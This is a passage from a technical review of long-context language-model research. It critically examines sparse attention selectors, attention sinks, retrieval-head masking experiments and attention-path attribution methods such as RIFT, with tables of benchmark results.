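These runs test whether the kept tokens are sufficient for a correct answer. A head that reads 2% of a 128,000-token context still reads 2,560 tokens. A correct answer may depend on one of them or on all of them, and the accuracy is the same either way. Distinguishing these cases requires a further test, such as removing some of the kept tokens or replacing them with an equal number chosen at random. The failure of StreamingLLM comes closest to such a control, but it shows only that the needle has to be among the kept tokens, which was already clear because the answer appears nowhere else in the prompt.

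The limit of ten keys also applies to each head separately, so an answer can depend on far more than ten tokens. Llama-3-8B has 32 layers with 32 heads each, and each head picks its own keys. With k = 10, the model can therefore read from the context 10,240 times to produce one new token, which is ten times the number of tokens in a typical leaderboard prompt. Many heads presumably pick the same keys, but the result doesn't rule out that the model reads the entire prompt.

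For the million-token run, Synk and colleagues filled the KV cache with dense attention and applied the selection only during decoding. A word that no head selected could therefore still affect the answer through a later token that had copied information from it during prefill. The leaderboard questions have a different weakness, because a model can answer many of them largely from what it learned in training, without needing to read much of the prompt.

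On RULER, the average score hides large differences between tasks, and eight of the 13 tasks are variants of the needle test. Synk and colleagues measured the share of attention scores each kind of task needs to reach 95% of its score with dense attention. Finding a single needle needs 0.001%, or about one token in 128,000. Tracking the values of variables needs 0.11%, question answering 0.23% and finding several needles 0.27%, but counting words needs 8.87%. Tasks with more spread-out attention needed a larger share (the correlation between entropy and the required share was 0.85), although word counting is such an outlier that it may account for much of this correlation.

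The scores at 131,072 tokens are also erratic. Dense attention scored 75.2 and 128 keys per head scored 73.6, but the score fell to 63.6 with 512 keys and 58.5 with 8,192 before recovering to 73.4 with 16,384. If the top 128 keys were the relevant ones and the rest were harmless, adding more should not have lowered the score by 15 points. The dip may be noise, but in that case the high scores are just as noisy.

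Attention mass does limit some of the damage that selection can do. Gao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Near-Oracle KV Selection via Pre-hoc Sparsity for Long-Context Inference*, treat a head as a device that picks one earlier position at random, with probabilities equal to its weights. They then ask how much the picked position reveals about the query and the context. If a selector drops tokens with an average total mass of δ, this quantity (the mutual information) changes by at most

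2 [h(δ) + δ log L]

where L is the number of positions and h(δ) = −δ log δ − (1 − δ) log(1 − δ). The quantity itself can never exceed log L. At 128,000 tokens, dropping 5% of the mass can change it by up to 13% of that maximum. Dropping 25%, which is what keeping only the keys behind 75% of the mass amounts to, can change it by up to 60%.

So the guarantee is loose unless the selector keeps nearly all the attention mass. It also covers only a head's attention weights, not its value vectors. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that a tighter bound does not directly guarantee accuracy. In the three-token contract example, "ninety" held 5% of the mass, and dropping it flipped the answer.

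### Tasks and models that tolerate sparsity

Nawrot and colleagues tested six methods in a much broader version of the experiment. Three skip comparisons between tokens during prefill (Vertical-Slash, FlexPrefill and Block-Sparse), and three limit which earlier tokens each new token can attend to during decoding (SnapKV, Ada-SnapKV and Quest). All six estimate from the input which tokens or blocks will get the most attention. The study used models from the Qwen 2.5, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 3 families with contexts of 16,000 to 64,000 tokens, plus some runs at 128,000 for Qwen and Llama.

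They sorted nine tasks by scope (how much of the text a task requires) and dispersion (how hard the necessary information is to locate).

| Kind of task | Tasks | Effect of sparsity |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One question about one document | SQuAD, QuALITY, TOEFL | Little loss even at 0.95 |
| Several separate lookups | Four needles; 16 questions about a story | Substantial loss at 0.8 to 0.9 |
| Wide scope | Finding the ten commonest words; finding the three chapters in which nobody buys anything | Loss at 0.5 to 0.67 with some methods |
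| High dispersion | Following chains of variables; finding the item acquired just before a given one | Loss at 0.5 to 0.67 with some methods |

Computing one in 20 query–key pairs, a sparsity of 0.95, is enough when the prompt gives the number of the document with the answer. The same sparsity can fail when the model must find the chapters in which nobody makes a purchase, because it has to check every chapter and no small set of passages is sufficient. Nawrot and colleagues warn that averaging over tasks, or testing only on single questions, hides such failures.

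Model size made no clear difference on average, but its effect varied with task difficulty. On two easy tasks at a sparsity of 0.95, the 72-billion-parameter Qwen model lost 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1, while the 7-billion one lost 0.50. On two hard tasks, the larger model lost 0.21 and the smaller one only 0.03. Nawrot and colleagues suggest that sparsity reduces a model's effective capacity, which hurts most when a task already needs all of that capacity. The small model also started from a lower score on the hard tasks, so it had less to lose, though the larger models lost more even as a share of their scores with dense attention.

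Models tolerated sparsity better on longer prompts. With one twentieth of the attention computed, they lost about 33% of their dense-attention score at 16,000 tokens, 26% at 32,000 and 20% at 64,000. But the budget also quadrupled over that range, from about 800 tokens to about 3,200. For the question-answering tasks, Nawrot and colleagues lengthened the prompts by adding distractor documents, so the share of the prompt that could matter fell as the prompt grew. High tolerance for sparsity may therefore reflect how much of a prompt is filler rather than how well the selector finds relevant tokens.

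### Attention sinks

Some tokens that receive the most attention contribute almost nothing through their content. In *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*, Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023) averaged the attention of Llama-2-7B over 256 sentences of 16 tokens each. In the first two layers the heads favored recent tokens, but in all later layers they attended heavily to the first token, regardless of its relevance. Xiao and colleagues called such tokens attention sinks and traced them to the softmax, which makes the attention weights add up to 1. The weight therefore has to go somewhere even when no token is useful to the head. Nearly every later token can attend to the first one, so it easily becomes a sink during training.

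They discovered the problem while trying to run models on endless text with a fixed amount of memory. The obvious approach, caching only the most recent tokens, fails as soon as the first tokens leave the cache. The table shows perplexity on books. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts the next token, and a perplexity of 10 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. The total cache size is the same across each row.

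| Model | Recent tokens only | With the first token | With the first four tokens |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-2-7B | 3359.95 | 11.88 | 9.59 |
| MPT-7B | 460.29 | 14.99 | 14.99 |
| Pythia-12B | 21.62 | 11.95 | 12.09 |
| Falcon-7B | 17.90 | 12.12 | 12.12 |

The damage ranges from moderate to total. Xiao and colleagues attribute it to the change in the softmax denominator. If the first token holds 90% of a head's weight, dropping it multiplies every other weight by ten, and the head then passes on a strong signal from tokens it had given little weight.

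"Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks" tests whether the content of the first four tokens matters by replacing them with line breaks. With only recent tokens in the cache, Llama-2-13B had a perplexity of 5158.07 on a book of 65,000 tokens. Perplexity was 5.40 when the cache also kept the original first four tokens, and 5.60 when it kept four line breaks in their place. So blocking access to these tokens ruins the model, while editing them hardly affects it. An explanation that highlighted them as important would correctly show that the model needs to attend to them, but would wrongly suggest that it relies on what they say.

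Xiao and colleagues also trained three 160-million-parameter models from scratch. One had an extra learned token at the start of every training sample, and keeping that one token in the cache was enough for stable predictions, with a perplexity of 18.01 compared with 1,235 without it. Another used a modified softmax whose weights need not add up to 1, so a head could attend to nothing. That model still depended on its first tokens, and its perplexity was 29,214 when the cache dropped them.

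Sinks complicate the earlier measurements of concentration. A head that puts 80% of its attention on the first token needs only that key to reach 75%, but the key gives no information about the rest of the text. Synk and colleagues included sinks in their counts, so some of the concentration they found in deeper layers could come from sinks. Nawrot and colleagues suspect a similar effect behind FlexPrefill's disappointing results. FlexPrefill gives each head as many tokens as it needs to cover a set share of its attention, and sinks can fill much of that share and leave out useful tokens that each get only a little. Several other methods they tested always keep the first four tokens, whatever their scores.

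### Different tokens in each layer and head

Even without sinks, the tokens that get the most attention differ between layers and heads. *Token Sparse Attention* (Jo, Kang and colleagues, 2026) took the most important 1% of tokens at each layer of LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct and measured how much these sets overlapped. The overlap was moderate between neighboring layers and fell quickly as the layers got further apart. Heads within layer 18 also ranked the tokens differently. A heatmap averaged over layers and heads may therefore show a ranking that no head uses.

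The top tokens also change from one query to the next. Gao and colleagues cite earlier work in which successive, very similar query vectors shared few top keys in a given head. But these top keys fall into clusters that shift only slightly, and adding their immediate neighbors recovered much of the overlap.

A token's past attention can be a poor guide to whether the model will need it later. H2O is an eviction method that adds up each token's attention scores and discards the tokens with the lowest totals. In a comparison by Gao and colleagues, it reduced Llama-2-7B-chat's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 23% to 10% under lenient grading. On CoQA, a set of conversational questions, accuracy fell from 60% to 50%. Their own method, which looks up the top keys again whenever the query has changed enough, scored 18% on GSM8K and 61% on CoQA with one of its settings.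 Gao and colleagues were testing a rival to their own method, and the model was weak at mathematics to begin with, but the losses are large enough to take seriously.

Jo and colleagues' method lets later layers select tokens that earlier layers skipped. Each head picks its own tokens and computes attention among those alone, and the method writes the results back into the full sequence. Tokens that a head skips keep their vectors through the residual connection. In LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct, the method made attention 1.36 times as fast at 128,000 tokens, and the average RULER score went from 87.01 to 87.02.

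The skipped tokens were dispensable in the layers where the method was applied, but some of them evidently mattered in other layers. The method skipped only the least-attended tokens, up to about 0.5% of the attention mass, and only in half of the layers. Jo and colleagues chose the layers where token vectors change least, after 200 trials on random sets of three layers showed that such layers tolerate sparsity best. When they applied the method to every layer, performance dropped substantially.

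### Weights of exactly zero

In all of these experiments someone cut off a tail of small but positive weights. Vasylenko, Pitorro and colleagues (2025), in *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention*, instead trained models whose attention function produces zeros by itself. They replaced softmax with α-entmax, which turns the scores sⱼ into weights

aⱼ = max(0, (α − 1)sⱼ − t)^(1/(α − 1))

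where the threshold t takes whatever value makes the weights add up to 1. As α approaches 1 the function becomes softmax, and at α = 2 it is the sparsemax that Meister and colleagues used in their classifiers. Vasylenko and colleagues used α = 1.5 in their experiments, which gives aⱼ = max(0, sⱼ/2 − t)².

For the three tokens of the contract example, with scores of 2.64, 1.61 and 0, the threshold is about 0.40. The line break gets a weight of 0.84, "period" gets 0.16 and "ninety" gets exactly zero. (A model trained with this function would have learned different scores.) Blocking "ninety" therefore changes nothing in this head, whereas under softmax it would raise the other two weights. Vasylenko and colleagues prove that under α-entmax, adding a token with a low enough score does not change the existing weights.

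A zero is thus firmer evidence than a small weight, but only about one head attending to one particular set of tokens. If an experimenter blocks the line break, the threshold falls and "ninety" gets a weight of 0.03. Editing "ninety" can also raise its score above the threshold, so the answer may depend on that word even though its weight is zero. The zero may also result from distance rather than content. In half of the heads, Vasylenko and colleagues used a position scheme that lowers a token's score in proportion to its distance, and with α-entmax this gives sufficiently distant tokens a weight of zero.

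The aim was to make models work on texts longer than their training texts. The tests compared plain α-entmax, softmax with a simple kind of length scaling, and ASEntmax, a version of α-entmax in which each head learns to rescale its scores with the length of the context. Small models trained on sequences of 64 tokens had to recall paired items from sequences of 65,536 tokens. Language models with 420 million parameters, trained on contexts of 2,048 tokens, had to find a short passage planted in a long text and to predict the text of scientific papers at 16,000 tokens.

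| Attention function | Recall at 65,536 tokens | Needle at 16,000 tokens | Perplexity on papers at 16,000 tokens |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Softmax | 3.0% | 0.8% | 12.71 |
| Softmax with length scaling | 26.7% | 75.2% | 12.31 |
| α-entmax | 9.3% | 1.2% | 10.07 |
| ASEntmax | 95.3% | 97.4% | 10.01 |

Vasylenko and colleagues credit sparsity for these gains, but the table shows that it played a smaller part in finding needles. Models with exact zeros but no length scaling found the needle about as rarely as softmax models did, while those with scaling but no zeros found it three times out of four. On the scientific papers, the zeros helped and scaling added little. Always keeping the 32 highest-scoring tokens did worst on the recall task, falling to 6.2% at only 256 tokens.

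Vasylenko and colleagues measured how well the models performed but did not intervene on the tokens that kept a positive weight, so they did not test whether the answers depended on all of those tokens or on only one or two. The tokens with positive weight were sufficient for each head's output by construction, since the rest contributed nothing to it.

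## Switching off the heads that retrieve facts

A model can find one fact (the "needle") among a million tokens even when each head attends to only one key per query, but that result doesn't show whether all the heads help find it or only a few. To test whether the model needs a particular head, an experimenter can leave the whole prompt in place, mask the head, usually by replacing its output with zeros, and rerun the needle test.

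### Scoring heads by what they copy

Wu, Wang and colleagues introduced the method in *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality* (2024). They hid a sentence in a long, unrelated text and asked the model to repeat it. One such sentence recommended that visitors to San Francisco eat a sandwich in Dolores Park on a sunny day. The researchers checked by hand that the model could not answer from what it had learned in training.

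While the model writes its answer, a head counts as copying a token if its largest attention weight falls on a token inside the needle and the model then writes that same token. The head's retrieval score on one test is

score = (number of needle tokens the head copies) / (number of tokens in the needle)

A head that copies nine tokens of a ten-token needle scores 0.9. Wu and colleagues ran about 600 tests per model, using three needles, 20 text lengths between 1,000 and 50,000 tokens, and ten positions in each text. They averaged each head's scores and called it a retrieval head if the average exceeded 0.1.

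In models from the Llama-2, Mistral, Yi and Qwen1.5 families, 45 to 73% of heads scored exactly zero, and only 3 to 6% passed the threshold. Some of the heads that passed were active on every needle (12 in a version of Llama-2-7B trained for long contexts), while weaker ones copied only certain phrases, such as "in Dolores Park". Fine-tuned models mostly kept the retrieval heads of their base models.

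The score counts only the token with the largest weight, so the head in the three-token contract example would get no credit for "ninety", the word that supplied most of the margin. The score also ignores the value vectors, so a head can score highly and still add little to the answer. Scoring therefore only identifies candidate heads, and the evidence that the model relies on them has to come from masking them.

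### The first masking experiment

Wu and colleagues masked the highest-scoring heads and tested the models on a new set of needle tests. With 50 retrieval heads masked, about 5% of the total by their count, every model scored below 50 out of 100. Masking the same number of random heads made much less difference.

When only a few heads were masked, the answers were incomplete, and a model might mention the sandwich but leave out the park. With more heads masked, it made up a fluent answer, such as visiting the Golden Gate Bridge. The heads seem to copy the sentence together, so when the strongest ones are removed, the others can still recover part of it.

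Wu and colleagues also tested Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 on more realistic questions, which GPT-4 wrote about single paragraphs from recent news articles. Masking retrieval heads lowered the model's F1 score by between 9.2% and 23.1%, while masking random heads had no significant effect. Wu and colleagues conclude that document questions "heavily rely" on retrieval heads, but these losses are much smaller than those on needle-in-a-haystack tests.

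### Replications in 2026

Bayram (2026), in *Does Rope Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?*, repeated the masking experiment with prompts of up to 4,096 tokens. Each needle contained a passphrase of five random characters, and an answer counted as correct only if it matched exactly. Masking 87 retrieval heads in OLMo-2-7B cut accuracy from 1.00 to 0.00, and masking 58 in Qwen2.5-7B cut it from 1.00 to 0.58. Masking the same number of random heads did not change accuracy in either model.

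Exact matching makes the contrast look as sharp as possible, because a model that gets four of the five characters right scores zero. Bayram also used a simpler detector than the original. It checks whether a head's largest weight falls on the needle where the answer begins, but not what the model then writes. A stricter detector, based on attention from the answer tokens back to the needle, picked largely different heads. The two sets overlapped by 47% in OLMo-2 and 22% in Qwen2.5 (heads in both sets as a share of heads in either). Some of the 58 heads in Qwen2.5 may therefore have been the wrong ones, which could explain why accuracy fell only partway.

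Masking the 87 heads tests whether they are necessary, although Bayram writes at one point that it establishes sufficiency. A test of sufficiency would keep those heads and mask the other 937.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Retrieval Heads See Images?*, extended the method to vision-language models and to prompts of up to 131,000 tokens. The original score does not work for images because the model cannot copy a word from a photograph, so they added up each head's attention from the question to the needle, then subtracted the same sum for a prompt in which "N/A" replaced the question. The subtraction removes attention that the needle would receive regardless of the question. They masked the highest-scoring 5% of heads, or 58 heads in Qwen3-VL-8B.

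Masking the heads found at a context length of 8,000 tokens also reduced accuracy on prompts of 100,000 to 131,000 tokens, to 9.1% for text needles and 0.0% for image needles. Masking the heads found at 128,000 tokens reduced accuracy on prompts of 8,000 to 35,000 tokens to 0.0% for both. Averaged over six models, about 71% of the text heads and 60% of the image heads found at 8,000 tokens were also in the set found at 128,000. The shared heads alone could explain these drops, so the result doesn't show that heads found at only one length matter at the other.

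The table gives accuracy or benchmark score, in percent, from experiments by Bayram and by Li and colleagues. For the questions about documents and slides, Li and colleagues masked every head that their detector had found on any of four needle tasks.

| Model and task | No masking | Retrieval heads masked | Random heads masked | Random heads from the same layers masked |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
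| OLMo-2-7B, passphrase | 100 | 0 | 100 | – |
| Qwen2.5-7B, passphrase | 100 | 58 | 100 | – |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, image needle | 55.0 | 0.0 | 35.7 | 22.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, long documents | 48.2 | 5.7 | 32.2 | – |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, slides | 71.2 | 8.9 | 52.6 | – |

Masking random heads did no harm on the passphrase task but lowered scores by 16 to 19 points on the harder tasks. Wu and colleagues suggest that engineers might save memory by discarding much of the KV cache for non-retrieval heads. The losses from random masking are a reason for caution, although masking a head completely is a harsher change than deleting its cache of older tokens.

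### Controls from the same layers, heads from other prompts

The image-needle row shows why the choice of control matters. Heads in different layers do different work, and retrieval heads are concentrated in certain layers. Heads drawn at random from the whole model fall mostly in other layers, so comparing against them doesn't separate the effect of switching off retrieval heads from the effect of disturbing their layers. When Li and colleagues drew the random heads from the same layers as the retrieval heads, the drop from switching off random heads rose from 19 points to 32. Disturbing those layers in general could therefore account for more than half of the 55-point drop from switching off retrieval heads.

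Masking the retrieval heads still reduced accuracy more than either control did, and the table may understate the difference because accuracy cannot fall below zero. But the zero is a little suspicious, since the model chooses among candidate images in this task and guessing would sometimes succeed. Li and colleagues report that masked models sometimes responded that the necessary context was missing, so part of the drop may reflect answers that chose no image.

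Shan, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations*, used a stricter design. They scattered up to ten records, each giving a city and its score, through passages of about 10,000 tokens, and asked Qwen3-8B and Gemma-4-E4B to count the records. They picked the retrieval heads on one set of prompts and masked those heads on prompts generated from other random seeds.

Choosing heads on one set of prompts and testing them on another avoids selection bias. Qwen3-8B has 1,152 heads, and some will attend to the records in a given set of prompts by chance or because of where the records are. If the experimenter masks the top-scoring heads on the same prompts used to choose them, the measured effect will partly reflect these coincidences. On new prompts, masking should still have an effect only for heads that retrieve records reliably.

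In direct mode, the models gave the count immediately, and Shan and colleagues masked heads only at the last token before the number. In thinking mode, the models first listed the records one by one, and the mask stayed on from the chosen record until the end of the output. All the controls masked random heads from the same layers.

| Model and mode | What masking changed | Retrieval heads | Same-layer random heads |
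| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen, direct | Count, as a share of the true count | 54.5% | 4.0% |
| Gemma, direct | Count, as a share of the true count | 24.7% | 6.0% |
| Qwen, thinking | Failures to list the next record | +60 points | +10 points |
| Gemma, thinking | Failures to list the next record | +80 points | +6.7 points |
| Qwen, thinking | Wrong final counts | +100 points | +36.7 points |
| Gemma, thinking | Wrong final counts | +100 points | +56.7 points |

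Masking the control heads had little effect when the mask covered a single step. But when the mask stayed on for the rest of the output, masking six arbitrary heads from the relevant layers made more than half of Gemma's final counts wrong. Without that control, a reader would attribute the whole 100-point effect to retrieval. Shan and colleagues note that the final count does not isolate any single act of retrieval, so the failure to list the next record is the better measure.

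The thinking-mode results come from only ten test prompts per model. The controls match the number of heads in each layer but not the size of their outputs. If retrieval heads write larger vectors than other heads in the same layer, zeroing them disturbs the model more for that reason alone.

### Too few heads or too many

The number of masked heads affects the result as much as the control does. Masking too few can make necessary heads look dispensable, because the remaining ones compensate. In thinking mode, Qwen3-8B still listed the next record correctly in at least nine of ten cases with up to 64 of its retrieval heads masked, but in only four of ten with 128 masked. When Shan and colleagues masked small groups, some unmasked heads in later layers attended more to the next record, though they did not test whether this preserved the accuracy. In Gemma, by contrast, masking a single head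 left only one correct answer in ten.

Bayram found a similar effect with a gentler intervention. Most current models encode the distance between tokens by rotating pairs of entries in each query and key at different speeds, and the slow pairs distinguish distant positions. Bayram zeroed the slow pairs in retrieval heads and left the rest of each head working. In Mistral-7B, accuracy fell by 0.005 when 31% of the retrieval heads were altered this way, by 0.225 at 62%, and by 0.69 when all of them were. Testing only a third of the heads would therefore have suggested that Mistral did not need them.

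The two detectors also gave different lists of necessary heads. In another run on Qwen2.5-7B, the lists overlapped by only 14%, but zeroing the slow entries in half of either list cut accuracy by more than 0.9. So a model's "retrieval heads" are not a single well-defined group, and a head missing from one list may still matter.

Masking too many heads damages the model in general. Li and colleagues masked different numbers of image-retrieval heads and tested the model on questions about long documents. With the top 1% masked, the model scored 23.3% and about 1% of its outputs were repetitive loops. At 5%, it scored 10.0% and 6% of outputs were repetitive. At 10%, it scored 3.3% and 28% of outputs were repetitive, so some of the wrong answers were unrelated to retrieval.

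Measuring perplexity on ordinary text can distinguish damage to retrieval from broader damage to the model. In OLMo-2, zeroing 16 slow entries in each of the 30 strongest retrieval heads cut passphrase accuracy from 1.00 to 0.885 but raised perplexity on text without a needle only from 2.17 to 2.19. In Qwen2.5-7B, the same change cut accuracy to 0.31 and raised perplexity by 10%, which suggests that its retrieval heads also have other functions.

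### Copying, tokens and reasoning

These experiments give good evidence that some heads are necessary for copying a passage out of a long prompt, especially when the control heads came from the same layers and the test prompts were new. But masking a head removes everything it reads, including the needle, the first token of the prompt and the question. The experiments therefore show that the answer depends on certain heads, but not which tokens it depends on.

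To get closer to the tokens, Li and colleagues left the retrieval heads running and blocked only their attention from the question and the answer to the needle. Accuracy on text needles fell from 100% to 20.6%, and on image needles from 55% to zero. So most of what these heads contributed to finding text needles depended on reading the needle. This test requires the experimenter to know beforehand where the answer is, which a user with a 200-page contract does not. (In a sparse model, a retrieval head can also fail because the selector has dropped the token it would have copied, which makes it a blind head.)

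Li and colleagues found that masking heads during both prefill and decoding did much more damage than masking them during decoding alone. The models evidently move some of the needed information while processing the prompt. The original retrieval score uses only the tokens a model writes in its answer, so it can miss heads that move information earlier.

It is less clear whether reasoning depends on retrieval heads. Wu and colleagues tested Mistral on knowledge questions, school mathematics and questions that combine several facts. Masking retrieval heads made little difference when the model gave only an answer, but hurt performance significantly when it wrote out its reasoning first. Li and colleagues saw a similar pattern on four tests of reasoning about images, where masking lowered accuracy by an average of 24.3 points for direct answers and 38.8 points for answers with written reasoning.

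Both results are compatible with the idea that the heads only copy. Written reasoning keeps repeating numbers and facts from the question, so a model that copies badly will reason from the wrong material. Wu and colleagues found such errors, where the masked model overlooked information in the question. Longer answers also take more steps under the mask, as Li and colleagues point out, and small errors can add up.

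The counting experiments separate copying the records from giving their total. Shan and colleagues let a model in thinking mode finish listing the records, then blanked out its internal vectors at chosen positions just before it gave the total. Blanking the records in the original passage left accuracy unchanged, at 97% for Qwen and 70% for Gemma. Blanking the list the model had written reduced accuracy to 1% and 15%, so by that point the total depended on the list rather than the original passage. The retrieval heads are needed to write the list, but this experiment did not test which heads produce the total from it.

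Information from elsewhere in the model also seems to affect where retrieval heads attend, and so what they copy next. Shan and colleagues replaced the internal vectors for one item in a list with those for the next item. If a model tracks its progress in these vectors, giving the third item the fourth item's vectors should make it skip the fourth record and continue with the fifth. Qwen skipped ahead in this way in 24 of 30 trials and Gemma in 21, compared with none and two when each item kept its own vectors. The vectors also held the content of the record, so the experiment doesn't isolate a pure counter. Needle tests would not reveal the parts of the model that supply this information, or the receiver heads that attend to particular sentences in a reasoning trace.

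### Training against the masked model

If retrieval heads matter for long contexts, the mistakes a model makes without them should be useful for training. Ma and Okazaki (2026) tested this in *From Interpretability to Performance* with a method called RetMask. They gave each model ordinary user requests and collected two responses to each request, one with the model intact and one with its retrieval heads masked. They then trained the model to prefer the intact model's responses, using direct preference optimization, a standard method for learning from pairs of better and worse responses.

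For comparison, they obtained the worse response in other ways. The table shows average scores at 128,000 tokens on HELMET, a benchmark that covers seven kinds of long-context task.

| Source of the worse response | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No extra training | 46.40 | 44.73 |
| A smaller model | 47.53 | 45.51 |
| Same model, random non-retrieval heads masked | 47.19 | 45.48 |
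| Same model, any random heads masked | 47.04 | 45.86 |
| Same model, retrieval heads masked | 48.68 | 45.62 |

Llama-3.1 gained 2.28 points from RetMask, and 0.79 points when non-retrieval heads were masked instead. About a third of the gain therefore doesn't depend on which heads were masked. The rest came largely from two tasks, answering with citations (from 3.09 to 5.25) and ranking passages by relevance (from 13.73 to 18.16). Training on a different collection of user requests gave a similar result.

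Qwen3 gained only 0.89 points, slightly less than it did with random heads. Ma and Okazaki attribute this to Qwen3's retrieval scores being spread over more heads, which lets the unmasked heads compensate and makes the two responses differ less. This explanation fits the evidence of compensation from the masking experiments, but they proposed it after seeing the results, which cover only four models.

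The training requests averaged 64 tokens, far shorter than the test prompts, so anything the models learned about using context came from short exchanges. After training, the retrieval scores of the masked heads in Llama-3.1 rose by an average of 0.051, compared with 0.001 for the other heads. The training therefore changed where those heads attend, but the score measures only attention. Masking the same heads again in the trained model would test whether the improvement depends on them.

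## Predicting a token's effect from attention weights

An experimenter has to know where a needle is to block attention to it. Someone reading a model's answer about a 200-page contract may not know which words the answer depends on, so they need a score for every word that predicts how much the answer would change if that word changed. Replacing each word in turn would measure this directly, but it takes one run of the model per word. Several methods try to get the same ranking from the attention weights of a single run, and an experimenter can test their predictions by replacing or removing text.

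### Scoring paths through the layers

The weights of one layer are a poor basis for such a score, because information can travel in steps. The answer might read "ninety" directly, or a full stop might copy the word in layer 10 and the answer might read the full stop in layer 20. Jin, Dong and Li (2026), in *RIFT*, therefore treat a transformer as a network with one point for each token after each layer. A line joins token j after one layer to token i after the next if i can attend to j. The strength of the line is

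c = (a + r) / 2

where a is the attention weight that i gives j in that layer, averaged over heads, and r is 1 if i and j are the same token and 0 otherwise. The r stands for the residual connection.

Attention rollout and attention flow, two older methods that Abnar and Zuidema proposed in 2020, use the same network. Rollout multiplies the strengths along each path from a token to the answer position (the last token of the prompt) and adds up the products. Flow treats each strength as the capacity of a pipe and computes how much water could run from the token to the answer position at once.

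RIFT scores a token using only its best path. It treats each line as a resistor with resistance 1/c and adds up the resistances along each path, which has one line per layer. The token's score is 1 divided by the lowest total among its paths.

Suppose that a model has 28 layers and that the answer position gives "ninety" a weight of 0.10 in layer 20. That step has a resistance of 2/0.10 = 20. In the other 27 layers the path stays at the same position, first at "ninety" and then at the answer position, and each of those steps has a resistance between 1 and 2. The total is between 47 and 74. If the answer position never gave "ninety" a weight above 0.01, the direct step alone would have a resistance of at least 200. A detour through the full stop, with two steps of weight 0.10, would have a total resistance of at most 92. A single step with a very low weight therefore adds much more resistance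 than an extra step with a moderate weight.

Searching for the best path takes little compute. The search starts at the last layer and works backwards, storing the lowest resistance from each point to the answer. Jin and colleagues scored every token of a prompt this way in 0.9 to 3.4 milliseconds on one CPU thread. Replacing every token took 4.4 seconds per prompt for their 1.7-billion-parameter model, on a GPU and without batching.

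### Why rollout and flow favor early tokens

Paths can only move forward through the text, so earlier tokens have more paths to the answer position. In a two-layer model with three tokens, the last token has one path, the middle token two and the first three. If all lines were equally strong, rollout would give the first token three times the score of the last, whatever the words were. With 28 layers, the token just before the answer position has 28 paths and a token 100 places back has about 3 × 10²⁷. Rollout adds up all of these paths, though most are very weak.

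Flow has the same bias for a different reason. All flow enters the answer position through its last-layer connections, and flow from a given token can arrive only through the connections from that token and later ones. The flow therefore cannot exceed the combined strength of those connections, and this sum never shrinks as the token moves earlier. In the instruction-tuned Qwen3-1.7B, the flow equaled this limit exactly.

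Flow mostly measures position. Jin and colleagues scored 12 tokens in each test prompt, and in 383 of the 384 Qwen3 prompts flow ranked all 12 from earliest to latest. In Llama-3.2-3B, flow's rank correlation with nearness to the answer was between −0.55 and −0.67. Rollout's correlation ranged from −0.54 to −0.91 across all the models.

Jin and colleagues originally expected a third measure, effective resistance, to work. It lets current spread over all the paths at once, as in a real circuit. But in exploratory runs it followed position almost as closely as flow did and had no useful correlation with the effects of replacing tokens. They then switched to the single path, and fixed their code, sample sizes and decision rule before measuring anything on new prompts, which makes the later results more credible. They tested only the standard versions of rollout and flow. Abnar and Zuidema had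 already expected a bias towards initial tokens in models that read left to right and suggested a correction, so a corrected version might do better.

### Testing RIFT on replaced tokens

The test covered 576 new prompts, three Qwen3 models and one Llama model, none with more than 4 billion parameters. In 448 of the prompts, the model had to look up a letter in a list of records such as "river: M", surrounded by unrelated prose. In harder versions, it had to follow a chain of two records or return the first of two conflicting values. The other 128 prompts were SQuAD questions about Wikipedia paragraphs that the model had answered correctly with one word.

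The 12 tokens scored in each prompt included the ones that led to the answer. Jin and colleagues replaced each token with another of the same kind, for example an unused letter for a letter, and measured the change in the answer margin, which is the logit of the right letter minus the logit of a letter that was not the value of any record. For the Wikipedia questions, they used the log-probability of the answer instead. They repeated this with a different random replacement. The effect to be predicted from a token's score is the average absolute change over the two replacements.

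The table gives rank correlations (1 if two rankings match, about 0 if they are unrelated). The third column compares the effects of the first and second replacements, and the columns to its right compare each score with the average effect.

| Task | Prompts | Agreement between two replacements | RIFT | Nearness to the answer | Rollout | Flow |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One lookup | 283 | 0.62 | 0.55 | −0.11 | 0.23 | 0.08 |
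| Chain of two lookups | 34 | 0.84 | 0.68 | 0.50 | −0.03 | −0.50 |
| First of two values | 131 | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.04 | 0.21 | −0.04 |
| Wikipedia questions | 128 | 0.65 | 0.68 | −0.15 | 0.32 | 0.14 |

RIFT predicts the effect of a single replacement less well than a second replacement does. Over the nine sets of prompts, RIFT's correlation with the effect of a single replacement was 0.48 to 0.63, which is 77 to 96% of the correlation between the two replacements (0.59 to 0.71). Its correlation with their average effect was higher, at 0.52 to 0.68, because an average of two noisy measurements is easier to predict than either one alone. This is why RIFT appears to do better than a second replacement on the Wikipedia questions. Jin and colleagues roughly estimate that a perfect score would correlate with the average effect at 0.86 to 0.91, so there is still room for improvement.

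Part of RIFT's success comes from finding the right record rather than ranking words finely. On the lookup tasks, a crude score that gave one value to every word in the relevant records and another to all other words would have reached 0.65 to 0.70, higher than RIFT. On the Wikipedia questions, RIFT beat a similar crude score by 0.68 to 0.61 for Qwen3 and 0.67 to 0.60 for Llama. It ranked the answer word first among the 12 words in 115 of the 128 prompts.

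RIFT is also much worse at predicting the direction of a token's effect than its size, since attention weights are never negative. When Jin and colleagues kept the sign of each change, RIFT's correlation fell to between 0.29 and 0.47, though rollout, flow and nearness reached at most 0.20.

The longest prompt had 307 tokens, and it is hard to say how much of this carries over to 128,000. Ranking the right word first among 12 is much easier than finding it among 128,000. A score that placed 99.9% of the irrelevant words below the right one would still leave about 128 words above it. RIFT would also be hard to store at that length because it needs every attention weight in every layer. For a 28-layer model at 128,000 tokens, that is about 230 billion numbers, even after averaging over heads. Fast implementations of attention don't return these weights.

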